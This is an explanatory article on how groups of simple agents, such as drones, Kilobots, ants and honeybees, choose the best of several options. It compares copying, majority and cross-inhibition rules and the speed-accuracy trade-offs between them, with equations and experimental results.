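# Speed, accuracy and environmental bias in best-of-n decisions by groups of simple agents

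## What is a best-of-n decision, and what counts as making it well?

A best-of-n decision is a group's choice of the highest-quality option among n options. A honeybee colony faces one when roughly half its members leave the old nest and must settle together in a new one. A colony of rock ants faces one when its nest in a crevice falls apart. Engineers in swarm robotics, the field that builds large groups of cheap robots that work without a leader, borrowed the problem from the insects. Each member of such a group knows a little about one option and exchanges information with its neighbours, and through these exchanges the group usually settles on one option.

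Suppose that 200 small drones start at a hub, where they meet and exchange opinions, and that the group can move to either of two sites. Each site has a quality, a number for how good it is, with a maximum of 1.0. The near site is 150 metres away and has quality 0.7, while the far site is 350 metres away and has quality 1.0. The far site is the right choice, but most drones will find the near site first.

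The figures come from *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020), in which simulated groups of 200 drones had to find the best site in range and move there. Each group started with four sites around it, at 150, 250 or 350 metres and with qualities from 0.7 to 1.0. The two-site example keeps only the extreme distances and qualities. Cody and colleagues labelled a decision easy when the best site was the closest and difficult when it was the furthest away, so the example is difficult.

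### What a simple agent can do

The simulated drones could explore up to 500 metres from the hub, but their messages carried only 30 metres. Their estimates of a site's quality had a 10% error, which is small next to the gap between the two sites' qualities, 0.7 and 1.0. A drone that visited both sites would nearly always rank them correctly, but the rules do not require any drone to visit both.

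Laboratory robots are even more limited. The Kilobot, which many of these experiments use, is 3.3 centimetres wide, moves about a centimetre per second on vibrating motors, and sends three-byte messages to robots 10 to 20 centimetres away. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, ran 50 Kilobots on a floor of red and blue tiles. Each robot stored and broadcast one opinion, meaning the option it currently supported. Individual estimates of quality varied widely around the true value. Under some rules an agent can also be uncommitted, meaning it has no opinion.

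Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2015), in *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm*, considered an objection to their own method, that each robot could simply visit every option and compare them. Their 100 Kilobots made about seven trips each in 90 minutes, and two trips would have been enough for each robot to see both sites. The researchers replied that direct comparison is more sensitive to noisy estimates and takes more work with every option added. They also noted that most honeybees visit only one or two of the available sites. They did not run the comparison strategy to test these arguments.

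*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* reports experiments on ant colonies choosing between nests. The same colonies chose as accurately and as fast when no ant could compare the nests as when comparison was possible. This fits a rule by which each ant judges a nest against a fixed internal standard and ignores the alternatives.

### The formal definition

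Later work still starts from the definition that Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo (2017), in *The best-of-n problem in robot swarms*, set down. A group of N robots faces options 1 to n. Option i has a quality ρᵢ, greater than 0 and at most 1, and a cost σᵢ, which is the average time that a robot needs to obtain one sample of that quality. The group has made a collective decision once M robots favour the same option, where

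M ≥ (1 − δ)N.

The designer picks δ, which can be 0 but must be well below 0.5. With δ = 0, every robot must agree, and the result is a consensus. With δ = 0.1, the 200 drones have made a decision once 180 of them back one site.

That inequality does not include quality. If 180 drones back the near site, the group has met the definition of a collective decision but has made a bad one. The field therefore needs more than one measure of success.

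Cost here means only the time it takes to sample an option. Energy use or danger counts as cost if it lengthens that time; otherwise the designer has to include it in quality. Robots must measure quality, but they don't need to measure cost, because it affects the group whether or not any robot knows about it.

Quality and cost can each be equal or unequal across the options, and unequal costs can work with quality or against it. That makes five variants, all of which the two sites can illustrate:

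| Quality | Cost | Two sites as an example | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | Both 1.0, both at 250 m | Either; the group only has to agree |
| Equal | Unequal | Both 1.0, at 150 m and 350 m | The near site |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.7 and 1.0, both at 250 m | The site with 1.0 |
| Unequal | Unequal, working with quality | 1.0 at 150 m, 0.7 at 350 m | The near site, on both counts |
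| Unequal | Unequal, working against quality | 0.7 at 150 m, 1.0 at 350 m | A trade-off for the designer to settle |

Valentini and colleagues called the last variant the most challenging, and in 2017 they found only two lines of research on it. In one, robots had to gather under the smallest shelter that could hold them all, although a larger shelter was easier to find. In the other, the richer of two foraging patches lay further away. Nearly all the other work in their survey, across all variants, considered only two options.

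For the variant in the table's last cell, the best option under the 2017 definition is a compromise between quality and cost, and someone has to decide how to weigh the two. But Cody and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if the group moved to the highest-valued site in its range, however far away it was, and Zakir and colleagues also scored by quality alone. That convention is reasonable for a group that will stay at its new site for a long time. It is less obviously right for a group that needs a site for ten minutes, for which a nearby site of quality 0.7 may be better. Most accuracy figures in this literature use the convention, so "wrong" in what follows means "not the highest quality".

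Environmental bias is any feature of the surroundings, including distance, that helps some options gain support regardless of their quality. The bias is negative if it favours a worse option and positive if it favours the best one, though some papers use the terms antagonistic and synergistic. Zakir and colleagues produced negative bias without using distance, by laying more blue tiles than red while making red the better option. A robot that formed its opinion from the tile beneath it then adopted the worse opinion more often. Sensing a blue tile takes no less time than sensing a red one, so the 2017 notion of cost, read strictly, does not quite cover this case.

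A best-of-n decision also identifies only the best option. *Collective Ranking of Environmental Signals through Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2026), a study of patrolling robots, uses the 2017 formulation as its reference point but departs from it because the robots must rank every point on their route by the severity of a signal.

### Exploring and advertising

Most of the rules share one cycle, which *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (Valentini, 2019) describes for robots in general. A drone whose current opinion is the far site flies there, samples its quality and flies back. In the hub it advertises, moving among the others and broadcasting its opinion for a while. Towards the end of that period it listens to its neighbours and applies a decision rule, such as copying one of them at random, which may change its opinion. It then flies to the site it now supports,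 even if its opinion has not changed, because repeated samples reduce the effect of noise in any single estimate. The cycle repeats until the group reaches a decision.

Importantly, drones outside the hub are silent, so a drone on its way to a site cannot recruit (cause another drone to adopt its opinion).

Two influences set how much advertising an option gets. The designer controls the first, direct modulation, in which agents advertise better options more. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo gave their Kilobots a base advertising time of 8.4 minutes and multiplied it by the estimated quality, so supporters of a site with quality 1.0 advertised for 8.4 minutes on average and supporters of a site with quality 0.5 for 4.2 minutes. By the same rule, drones that back the far site would advertise for ten seconds for every seven seconds by drones that back the near site. The Kilobots drew their times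 at random around the average, because without that randomness they tended to synchronize, and patches of the hub could then get stuck on different opinions. The drones of Cody and colleagues varied how often they shared an opinion instead of for how long, with the same effect. Honeybees do something similar with the waggle dance.

Indirect modulation comes from the environment. Certain ants find the shorter of two paths to food although no ant measures either path. Ants on the short path finish their trips sooner, so they reinforce its scent trail more often, and the colony shifts towards it. When all the options have equal quality, indirect modulation is enough by itself, and the agents don't need to measure anything. In the drone example, however, it favours the near site, which is the wrong choice. Near-site drones return sooner and so spend a larger part of their time in the hub, where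 others can hear them. They are also more numerous early on, since a close site is easier to discover. Direct modulation favours the far site, and which effect is stronger depends on the distances, the qualities and the length of the advertising period.

### Measuring a good decision

Accuracy is the share of runs in which the group picks the best option, but researchers measure it in different ways. Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues (2015), in *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*, simulated colonies of 100 ants choosing between a good nest and a poor one. A run ended when one nest held half the colony, and accuracy was the share of 10,000 runs that the good nest won, excluding runs in which all the ants returned to the old nest. Zakir and colleagues required at least 75% of the agents to be on the best option within 200,000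 time steps, so a group that never decided scored the same as one that chose wrongly. Switching between these two definitions could change a rule's measured accuracy considerably.

Decision time has the same problem to a lesser degree. Masuda and colleagues stopped timing when a nest reached its threshold. Cody and colleagues stopped when the group had finished moving, so their times include a longer flight when the group chooses the far site. At the drones' speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the difference is about 12 seconds, which matters little in decisions that take minutes.

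A quorum is the number or share of supporters at which agents treat the decision as made. *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* (Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks, 2010) describes how rock ants use one. A scout that finds a suitable nest slowly leads one nestmate there, and the recruit inspects the nest itself before recruiting others. Once the number of ants in the new nest passes a threshold, the scouts switch to carrying nestmates and brood, which is much faster. Cody and colleagues gave their drones a cruder rule. Each drone stored its last 15 messages and treated the decision as made once all 15 came from supporters of one site. In both cases the agents themselves detect the quorum and act on it. The 75% threshold of Zakir and colleagues is different, because only the experimenters apply it and the robots do not respond to it.

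Groups of real robots rarely reach full consensus. In a 2015 experiment with 100 Kilobots, the majority for the better site passed 95% but never reached 100%, because some robots lost their calibration or ran out of battery. Designers may not want full consensus if the quality of the options can change over time, since a minority that keeps visiting other options gives the group a way to notice the change.

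Cohesion is how far the group ends up united on one option, right or wrong. Zakir and colleagues measure it as the share of agents that hold the majority opinion. *Speed-cohesion trade-offs in collective decision making in ants* (Franks, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) compares it to precision in statistics, because shots can land close together and still miss the target. In the paper's experiments with 32 rock ant colonies, which held accuracy constant and varied the urgency, colonies were less united when they decided quickly than when they decided slowly. Splitting is common in ants. When Stroeymeyt and colleagues offered colonies two equally good nests that were new to them, all 33 colonies initially split, and 29 of 33 split even after a week to get to know one of the two. Neither nest was a wrong choice, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed these splits. A split can harm a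 group of robots, since those that back the minority site may get lost when the rest move off, although some of the ant colonies reunited within a day.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two groups of 200 drones, A and B, follow different rules and each choose between the near and far sites in four runs. A group has decided when 75% of its drones back one site, and a run lasts at most 20 minutes.

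| Run | Back the far site (1.0) | Back the near site (0.7) | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, run 1 | 3% | 97% | 3 min |
| A, run 2 | 2% | 98% | 3 min |
| A, run 3 | 96% | 4% | 4 min |
| A, run 4 | 4% | 96% | 3 min |
| B, run 1 | 56% | 44% | None |
| B, run 2 | 61% | 39% | None |
| B, run 3 | 54% | 46% | None |
| B, run 4 | 57% | 43% | None |

Group A is fast, and its average cohesion is about 97%, but it picks the best site in only one run out of four. In Group B, the larger camp backs the best site in every run, so B scores 100% if that is how accuracy is defined. If accuracy instead requires a 75% majority for the best site within the time limit, B scores zero, which is worse than A. B's average cohesion is 57%, and a move to the far site would leave more than 80 drones behind in a typical run.

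Simulations of 100 agents that Zakir and colleagues published in 2025 produced groups like Group B. Under the copying rule, when agents sometimes took an opinion from a source other than their peers, the group tended to hover near an even split, with a slight lean towards the better option. Random fluctuations occasionally carried it over the 75% line, more often on the better side. Those runs counted as accurate decisions, even though the group had not settled and the same dynamics kept pulling it back towards the split.

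## How do agents that each back one option come to agree on the best?

Simple agents reach agreement by repeatedly changing one another's opinions. Three rules for these changes come up most often. Under direct-switch, an agent copies the opinion of one neighbour. Under the majority rule, it polls several neighbours and adopts the majority opinion. Under cross-inhibition, an agent that hears a rival opinion gives up its own and stays uncommitted until another agent recruits it. The rules differ most in what happens to a group that initially favours a worse option.

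Placing both sites of the drone example 250 metres from the hub removes the environmental bias. Their qualities are still 1.0 and 0.7. Let a be the share of drones that back the better site, b the share that back the worse one, and u the share that are uncommitted. The equations below describe how these shares change in a very large group with a well-mixed hub, where a drone is equally likely to hear any other. Real groups only approximate this. Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016), in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, point out that imperfect mixing usually just slows the decision, but that a group may never agree if like-minded robots form clusters. Their Kilobots wandered at random around the hub while advertising, which helped to break up such clusters.

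### Direct-switch: copying one neighbour

When a drone finishes advertising, it picks a random drone among those it can hear and adopts that drone's opinion, regardless of how good the advertised site is. Supporters of the better site advertise more, which biases the choice toward them. If the hub is evenly split and messages for the two sites arrive in a ratio of 10 to 7, the drone copies a supporter of the better site with probability 10/17, or about 59%.

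That small edge is all the rule needs. Only meetings between the two camps can change anything, and these occur in proportion to a times b. Supporters of the better site win converts at rate qa·a·b, where qa is its quality, and lose them at rate qb·a·b. The difference is

da/dt = (qa − qb)ab, with a + b = 1.

With qualities of 1.0 and 0.7, the ratio of a to b grows by about 35% per time unit. One unit is the average gap between two messages from a supporter of a site with quality 1.0. Going from 50% to 90% support raises that ratio from 1 to 9, which takes ln 9 / 0.3, or about 7.3 time units. Going from 10% to 90% takes twice as long, about 14.6. If the qualities were 1.0 and 0.95, both would take six times as long.

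The equation is the one that Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, give for the weighted voter model, once their extra terms for independent behaviour are set to zero. The original version looks different. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014), in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*, tracked agents at the sites and agents in the hub separately, which takes four equations. They varied how long agents advertise and not how often. If visits to the sites are very short, their four equations reduce to

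da/dt = (1/qb − 1/qa)ab / g,

where g is the average advertising time for a site of quality 1.0. The growth from 50% to 90% then takes about 5.1 times g. In this version the better site gains because its supporters advertise for longer and so reconsider less often. The two versions run on different clocks, but the curve has the same shape and the end states are the same.

Those end states are a = 1 and a = 0, full consensus on the better site or on the worse one. The first is stable because, under the equation, a few drones that switch to the worse site will return. The second is unstable. If 1% of the drones back the better site and 99% the worse one, the better site's share grows slowly at first and reaches 90% after about 23 time units. A large group using direct-switch therefore finds the better site from any starting point that includes some supporters of it. If no drone supports it,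 copying cannot bring that opinion back.

In small groups chance matters more. From the rates at which single agents change sides, one can work out the probability that k supporters of the better site in a group of N end up converting everyone:

(1 − (qb/qa)^k) / (1 − (qb/qa)^N).

Among 200 drones, a single supporter of the better site wins over the whole group about 30% of the time, and ten supporters do so about 97% of the time. A group of ten that starts evenly split agrees on the better site in about 86% of cases. Valentini and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2014 simulations with qualities of 1.0 and 0.875. With ten agents, the chance of a correct consensus was not much better than the initial share of correct opinions. With 500, a correct consensus was close to certain for almost any starting share. Noise in the agents' estimates of quality did not affect the chance of a correct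 consensus, at least at the levels they tried.

All of this assumes that agents change their opinions only by copying. Reina and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting agents occasionally switch opinion regardless of their neighbours, or by adding zealots, agents that broadcast one opinion and never change it. If each drone switches on its own about once every 20 time units, support for the better site settles at about 86% when the sites' qualities are 1.0 and 0.7. When they are 1.0 and 0.95, it settles at about 62%, short of the 75% that Zakir and colleagues counted as a decision. Even a tiny group of zealots on each side has a similar effect when the options are close in quality. This is how the copying groups described earlier could hover near an even split while leaning towards the better option, because the difference in quality had only a weak effect and independent changes of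 opinion kept undoing it.

### The majority rule: joining the larger camp

The majority rule keeps the cycle of exploring and advertising and changes only the last step. In the 2015 experiments with 100 Kilobots, Valentini and colleagues had each robot record its neighbours' opinions for three seconds before leaving the hub, add its own, and adopt the most common opinion. In a tie, it kept its own. They kept the recording time short so that robots would not act on outdated opinions.

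Suppose a drone backs the worse site and hears four neighbours. If three of them back the better site, the count, including the drone's own vote, is three to two and the drone switches. If only two do, the count is two to three and it stays. Under direct-switch, it would switch with probability 3/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. The majority rule therefore exaggerates any lead among the neighbours, whichever site is ahead.

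In an earlier form of the rule, robots did not measure quality. *Self-Organized Collective Decision-Making in Swarms of Autonomous Robots* (Valentini, 2014) describes robots that carried objects too heavy for one robot along either of two paths. They formed teams of three, and each team took the path that most of its members favoured. The whole group usually settled on the shorter path, for the same reason that ants find the shorter route to food. In Valentini's analysis of finite groups, the number of team decisions before consensus varied widely from run to run.

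The simplest case with quality-based advertising shows what the rule does to the end states. Let each drone hear two neighbours, and let trips to the sites be very short. A supporter of the worse site switches only if both neighbours back the better one, which happens with probability a². A supporter of the better site switches with probability b². Since drones reconsider after an average of qb·g or qa·g, depending on their opinion,

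da/dt = (ab/g)(a/qb − b/qa).

The bracket is zero when a/b = qb/qa, which means 41% support for the better site if the qualities are 1.0 and 0.7. Above this threshold the better site takes over, and below it the worse site does. Both full consensus states are stable, so the 1% minority that would have won under direct-switch dies out. With four neighbours instead of two, the threshold rises to about 44%, and it approaches 50% as drones hear more neighbours. Longer trips lower the threshold, towards 33% of the whole group, because supporters of the better site then make up a larger share of the drones in the hub.

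Valentini and colleagues made the same point in 2014 about the earlier path-choosing robots. The majority rule is guaranteed to select the best option only if that option's initial support exceeds a threshold. An evenly split group starts above the threshold, but in a small group chance can push support below it. In 2015 the researchers found that the majority rule was faster than copying but less accurate.

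### The honeybee stop signal

Cross-inhibition came into the field from biology. In many models of how brains decide, groups of neurons that gather evidence for rival options also suppress one another. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley et al. (2011) looked for similar suppression among scout bees choosing a nest, and expected to find it.

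Biologists already knew of a honeybee signal that could serve this purpose. A bee that has met danger at a food source returns to the hive and gives stop signals to nestmates dancing for the same source. The signal is a vibration of about 350 hertz that lasts around 150 milliseconds, and the sender usually delivers it by butting the dancer with her head. One signal rarely ends a dance, but a dancer is more likely to quit after several.

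Seeley's team recorded scouts dancing for nest sites on five swarms and found that they received stop signals too. On the first two swarms, 23 of 40 dancers received them, and those dancers stopped on average 36 seconds after the first signal. On the other three, the team recorded 525 signals in 109 dances, mostly clustered towards the ends of the dances. They took this as evidence that the signals caused the dancers to stop. If signals had merely become more common as a dance went on, long dances should have received many in the middle, but they did not.

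In the key experiment, the team took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and offered each two identical nest boxes. To see which bees were signalling to which, they marked visitors to one box with pink paint and visitors to the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from bees that had visited the other box and only 24 from bees that had visited their own. The difference was too large to be explained by the numbers of marked scouts from each box. In two further swarms offered only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

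Once a swarm had made its choice, scouts no longer aimed their stop signals mainly at dancers for the rival box. They gave 185 to those dancers and 210 to dancers for their own box. The researchers suggested that stopping dances for both boxes keeps the scouts at home, ready for the flight to the new nest.

The choice experiment used only two swarms, each offered two identical boxes. It is good evidence that bees inhibit rivals, but it did not directly test whether inhibition helps a swarm choose the better of two unequal sites. The team also did not know how a bee recognises a rival dancer. They thought the paint was unlikely to be the cue, since unmarked bees in the earlier swarms also gave stop signals, and suggested that scouts might read the location from the dance or use scent.

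To find out what the signal does for a swarm, they wrote equations for three possible mechanisms and tested each on two equal sites. Direct-switch left the swarm deadlocked, because with even slight decay in the scouts' commitment, any lead one site gained shrank until the swarm was evenly split again. Stop signals delivered to every dancer alike gave the same result. Stop signals aimed only at rivals also failed if they were rare, but above a certain frequency the even split became unstable and the swarm settled on one site at random. A deadlocked swarm may never take off, or may split in the air, so a random choice between equal sites is much better than no choice.

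### Cross-inhibition for two options

Engineers adopted a simplified form of this mechanism. In *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (2015), an agent that receives an inhibitory signal stops recruiting and becomes uncommitted. It can then discover an option itself or wait for another agent to recruit it. In real swarms, stopping a recruiter usually takes several signals, but in the models one meeting is enough.

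The bare version for two sites has only recruitment and inhibition. Two kinds of meeting matter:

1. A committed drone meets an uncommitted one and recruits it, at a rate proportional to the quality of its site.
2. A committed drone meets a supporter of the other site and makes it uncommitted, again at a rate proportional to the quality of its own site.

So the better site gains from the first kind of meeting and loses from the second:

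da/dt = qa·a·u − qb·a·b

db/dt = qb·b·u − qa·a·b

with u = 1 − a − b. Reina and colleagues print these equations with everything divided by qb, so that only the ratio of the two qualities appears and time runs on a different scale. Multiplying back gives the form here.

When 99% of a group backs the worse site and 1% backs the better one, each supporter of the better site constantly meets rivals and loses its opinion at a rate of about 0.7 per time unit. The minority can replace these losses only by recruiting uncommitted drones, which stay below 3% of the group and are mostly recruited by supporters of the worse site. The minority therefore halves roughly every time unit and disappears, so consensus on the worse site is stable. By the same reasoning, consensus on the better site is stable too. Under direct-switch, the minority grew because it could recruit directly from the majority.

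Between the two stable states lies a balance point at which nothing changes. It requires qa·u = qb·b and qb·u = qa·a, and dividing one by the other gives

a/b = qb²/qa².

With qualities of 1.0 and 0.7, the ratio is 0.49, so the better site has 0.49/1.49, or about 33%, of the committed drones. Of all the drones, roughly 22% back the better site, 46% back the worse one and 32% are uncommitted. Quality is squared because it affects both recruiting and inhibiting, so a smaller group of more active advertisers balances a larger one. The balance is unstable, and a small push either way sends the group to consensus on one site or the other.

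The outcome therefore depends on how the group starts. The better site wins if the drones are evenly split, or if most are uncommitted and each site has a few scouts, because its following grows faster while there are many drones left to recruit. But if every drone is already committed, solving the equations numerically shows that the better site needs about 35% of them to win. This threshold falls as the gap in quality widens, from 47% of the committed drones with qualities of 1.0 and 0.95 to 20% with qualities of 1.0 and 0.5.

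These figures assume that supporters of better sites also inhibit more strongly. In some honeybee models, including the one by Seeley's team, the strength of the stop signal does not depend on site quality. If that is right, quality counts only once, and the balance point for sites of quality 1.0 and 0.7 moves from 33% to 41%. Both consensus states remain stable, so the main difference from copying does not depend on this assumption. Most models also make inhibition proportional to the number of agents sending the signal, though *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (2024) uses a non-linear response.

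The main drawback of cross-inhibition is that a group can lock in to a stable consensus on the worse option. Its benefit is that it helps the group reach and keep a consensus. Reina and colleagues put 100 Kilobots in an arena, evenly split between two equally good options, and made 20 of them zealots, ten for each side. The other 80 robots failed to agree within an hour by copying, but with cross-inhibition they agreed quickly and stayed in agreement. Just four zealots were enough to keep a copying group undecided for most of the hour. With 30 zealots, cross-inhibition still produced a large majority, but it changed sides more than once. According to the equations, no stable majority exists for equal options when more than 40% of the group are zealots.

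Zealots prevent agreement under direct-switch, but they can improve the decision of a cross-inhibition group. When the options differ in quality, a moderate number of zealots on both sides removes the stable consensus on the worse option and leaves the one on the better option in place. The group can then recover from a bad early choice, though its final majority is smaller. The larger the difference in quality, the fewer zealots are needed.

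The researchers also questioned whether accuracy is the right measure. A group that moves to a site of quality 0.95 when one of 1.0 was available makes an error but loses almost nothing. They argued that in nest choice and foraging, a group benefits according to the value of the option it picks. Cross-inhibition does well by this measure because it errs mostly when the options are similar. The argument is convincing for 0.95 against 1.0 but weaker for 0.7 against 1.0, where the bare equations still allow a group to lock in to the worse site.

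### Holding back when every option is poor

In the model so far, the group always chooses something. Multiplying both qualities by the same number changes only how fast the bare equations run, so two terrible sites would produce a decision just as surely as two excellent ones. A honeybee swarm does better to wait if both sites are terrible, because its scouts may still find a good one. Value-sensitivity means that behaviour depends on how good the options are, as well as on which is better.

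Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, found it in the fuller honeybee model, which has two more processes. Uncommitted scouts discover sites for themselves, more often if the site is good, and committed scouts abandon sites of their own accord, more often if the site is poor. Quality is also measured on a different scale, as a value v that should be at least 1 and has no upper limit. Discovery and recruitment happen at rate v, abandonment at rate 1/v, and inhibition at a fixed rate β.

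For two sites of equal value, the even split is stable as long as β is below

4v³ / (v² − 1)²

and unstable above it. Suppose β is 2. For two sites of value 2 the threshold is about 3.6, so the swarm stays balanced between them, with some scouts still uncommitted and free to explore. For two sites of value 3 the threshold is about 1.7, and the swarm picks one at random.

When sites are poor, scouts keep abandoning them, so the camp backing each site stays small. Scouts from rival camps seldom meet, so inhibition is weak, while new discoveries keep adding scouts to both camps equally. When sites are good, the camps are large and their scouts meet often. Any small lead lets the larger camp inhibit the smaller one more than it is inhibited in return, so the lead grows. No scout needs to know the threshold or judge whether the sites are good enough.

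In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, a group stayed deadlocked between two poor options until a third, better one appeared, and then chose it. A swarm cannot wait indefinitely, because it lives on the honey it carried from the old nest. The researchers proposed that scouts could gradually increase inhibition, which lowers the value an option needs for the swarm to settle on it. In another simulation, a slow increase broke a deadlock between two equal options. Their only evidence from real bees was a rough fit with an older field result, in which swarms chose one good nest site over four mediocre ones.

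Strong inhibition has a drawback here as well. When one option is better and β is low, the model has a single stable state, which leans towards the better option. Increasing β strengthens this lean, possibly enough to reach the quorum, but beyond a certain point a second stable state appears, on the worse option. The minimum difference in value needed to prevent this second state grows roughly in proportion to the average value, much as people need a larger difference to tell two heavy weights apart than two light ones.

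*When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* (2014) compares the honeybee model with the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology that adds up the difference in evidence between two options until the total reaches a limit. Drift-diffusion responds only to the difference, so it treats two equally bad options the same as two equally good ones. The honeybee model distinguishes these cases, but when one option is clearly better it behaves much like drift-diffusion.

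### More than two options

Direct-switch extends to any number of options. An option gains support if its quality is above the average, weighted by each option's current support, and loses support if it is below. The average rises as support moves to better options, until only the best is still above it, so a second-best option may gain support at first and then lose it. Agreement takes longer with more options because the best one starts with a smaller share. With one site of quality 1.0 and three of quality 0.7, all starting at 25%, the best one needs about 11 time units to reach 90%, compared with 7.3 when it has a single rival.

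In the honeybee model, by contrast, settings that work for two options can fail for three. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, tried the settings of Pais and colleagues on three equally good options and found that the group could not choose. They proved that breaking the tie would require a negative β, which has no meaning for an inhibitory signal, so the three camps stayed equal however strong the stop signals were.

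Their solution was to strengthen recruitment along with inhibition. They made both proportional to quality and introduced a ratio r, which compares how much agents influence each other (recruitment and inhibition) with how much they act alone (discovery and abandonment). The bare two-site equations above correspond to an infinite r, since nobody there acts alone, and in that limit ties between any number of equal options are unstable. At finite r, there are two thresholds for N equal options of value v:

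r₁ = N − 2 + 1/v² + 2√(2N − 3)/v

r₂ = N(N − 3) + 2 + 1/v² + ((N − 1)/v)·√(4 + v²(N − 2)²)

Below r₁ the group always ends up undecided. Between r₁ and r₂ it may stay undecided or choose, depending on whether chance gives one option a large enough lead. Above r₂ it always chooses. With two options the thresholds coincide, so the middle zone does not exist. For options of value 5 they work out as follows:

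| Equal options | r₁: undecided below this | r₂: always chooses above this |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 24.1 |
| 7 | 6.4 | 60.1 |

The first threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of options, and the second roughly in proportion to the square of that number. A group that must reliably break ties among seven good options needs about 14 times the signalling ratio that is enough for three.

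Setting r very high would solve that problem but could let the group agree on an inferior option. Reina and colleagues found this when they studied one superior option among several inferior ones, which is closer to the usual best-of-n decision. With three options, and the inferior ones half as good as the best, a low r guaranteed the right choice but a high r did not. With inferior options 90% as good, only a low r ensured that the group avoided them, but then fewer than half of its members might back the best one, too few for many quorums. At 97%, no value of r ruled out the inferior options, although choosing one would then be only slightly worse than choosing the best.

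They suggested that agents should start with little signalling and increase it over time. Early on, the group would lean towards the best option without committing. As signalling increased, it would commit to a decision, and would eventually break any tie. Each agent could do this on its own by gradually recruiting and inhibiting more. They supported this by following the stable states of the equations as r rises, and did not test it on robots or bees.

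Bees may not need such a schedule. The amount of signalling that best separates one superior site from its rivals grows only linearly with the number of sites, and several equally good sites within flying distance are probably rare. Reina and colleagues therefore proposed that evolution could have tuned the ratio to the number of suitable cavities a swarm typically finds. European honeybee swarms can pick out one superior site among five, which is consistent with this proposal, but Reina and colleagues report no measurement of the ratio in a real swarm.

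## Why do faster group decisions tend to be less accurate?

Even when both sites are 250 metres from the hub, so that the surroundings favour neither, a group can settle on the worse one. Each drone that adopts an opinion starts advertising it, which makes the next drone more likely to adopt it too. This positive feedback produces agreement, but it also enlarges any lead, including one that arose by chance.

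Chance leads are common early on. If each of the first ten drones is equally likely to find either site, at least seven of them will back the worse one about 17% of the time. If 200 drones each chose independently, a split that lopsided would practically never happen. But most drones pick up their opinions from the first ten, so an early chance lead spreads before other errors can cancel it out.

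The difference in advertising has the opposite effect. Suppose 40% of the drones back the better site, of quality 1.0, and 60% back the worse one, of quality 0.7. Since supporters of the better site advertise more, about 49% of the messages in the hub are for it. If every drone copies one message at random, support for the better site rises from 40% to 49% in a single round. If every drone instead counts all the messages and sides with the majority, the whole group adopts the worse site in that round. Counting is faster because it turns a narrow lead into unanimity, even when the lead is for the worse site.

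Strong positive feedback can build up support for the first option a group detects before the group discovers better ones, according to a 2014 review, *Collective decision-making in microbes*. Feedback can also be too weak. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) found in a model that the chance of picking the best option is highest at one particular strength of feedback. That strength depends on the number of options, so adding an option may change which one the group prefers.

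### The Kilobot experiments

Valentini and colleagues tested the majority rule on 100 Kilobots in 2015 and published a fuller analysis of the same design in 2016. The robots started in a nest one metre square, with a site on either side at equal distances. One site had quality 1.0 and the other 0.5. Kilobots lying upside down beneath the transparent floor broadcast these values to any robot that entered a site. At the start, 50 robots backed each site.

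The experimenters varied how many opinions a robot could count before it adopted the majority opinion. The limit was five in one setting and 25 in the other, including the robot's own opinion. Few robots had 24 others in range, so the higher limit rarely restricted the count. Robots counted 4.4 opinions on average in the first setting and 8.6 in the second. Each setting had ten runs of 90 minutes.

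The better site passed 90% support after about 60 minutes with the higher limit and about 70 minutes with the lower one. The 2016 statistical model gave 95% confidence intervals of 55 to 69 minutes and 66 to 80 minutes, which overlap slightly. The difference between the two growth curves only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

The robot experiments showed that larger neighbourhoods are faster, but not that they are less accurate, because all 20 runs ended with a large majority for the better site. The task was probably too easy to reveal a loss of accuracy. With the robots' measured travel and advertising times, and three opinions per vote, the equations give a balance point between the two outcomes at about 26% support for the better site. A group that starts at 50% is very unlikely to fall that far by chance.

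The evidence for the loss of accuracy comes from the models. In the equations, the initial support that the better site needs rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of opinions counted, so the group picks the better site from fewer starting points. The loss is larger when the site qualities are 1.0 and 0.5 than when they are 1.0 and 0.9, because in the second case the threshold is already high for small neighbourhoods. Each doubling of the neighbourhood also increases speed by only about half as much as the previous doubling. The equations predicted decisions about three times faster than those of the real robots, which the researchers attributed to robots getting in one another's way. After they corrected for this and for a delay at the start, the models fitted the runs well.

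Some settings reduce both speed and accuracy. Robots that count an even number of opinions, for example, do worse on both than robots that count one more or one fewer. An even count can end in a tie, and a tied robot keeps its opinion, which favors whichever opinion is already more common.

Valentini and colleagues compared the majority rule with the weighted voter model only in their models, since further robot experiments would have been expensive. For the Kilobot task, the majority rule was 1.61 times as fast in the 2015 equations and 1.89 times as fast in the 2016 simulations of 100 agents, with no difference in accuracy when the agents started evenly split between the sites. When fewer than half the agents initially backed the better site, the weighted voter model was more accurate. With site qualities of 1.0 and 0.99, the majority rule was up to 20 times as fast, and it was also more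 accurate when the better site started with a majority.

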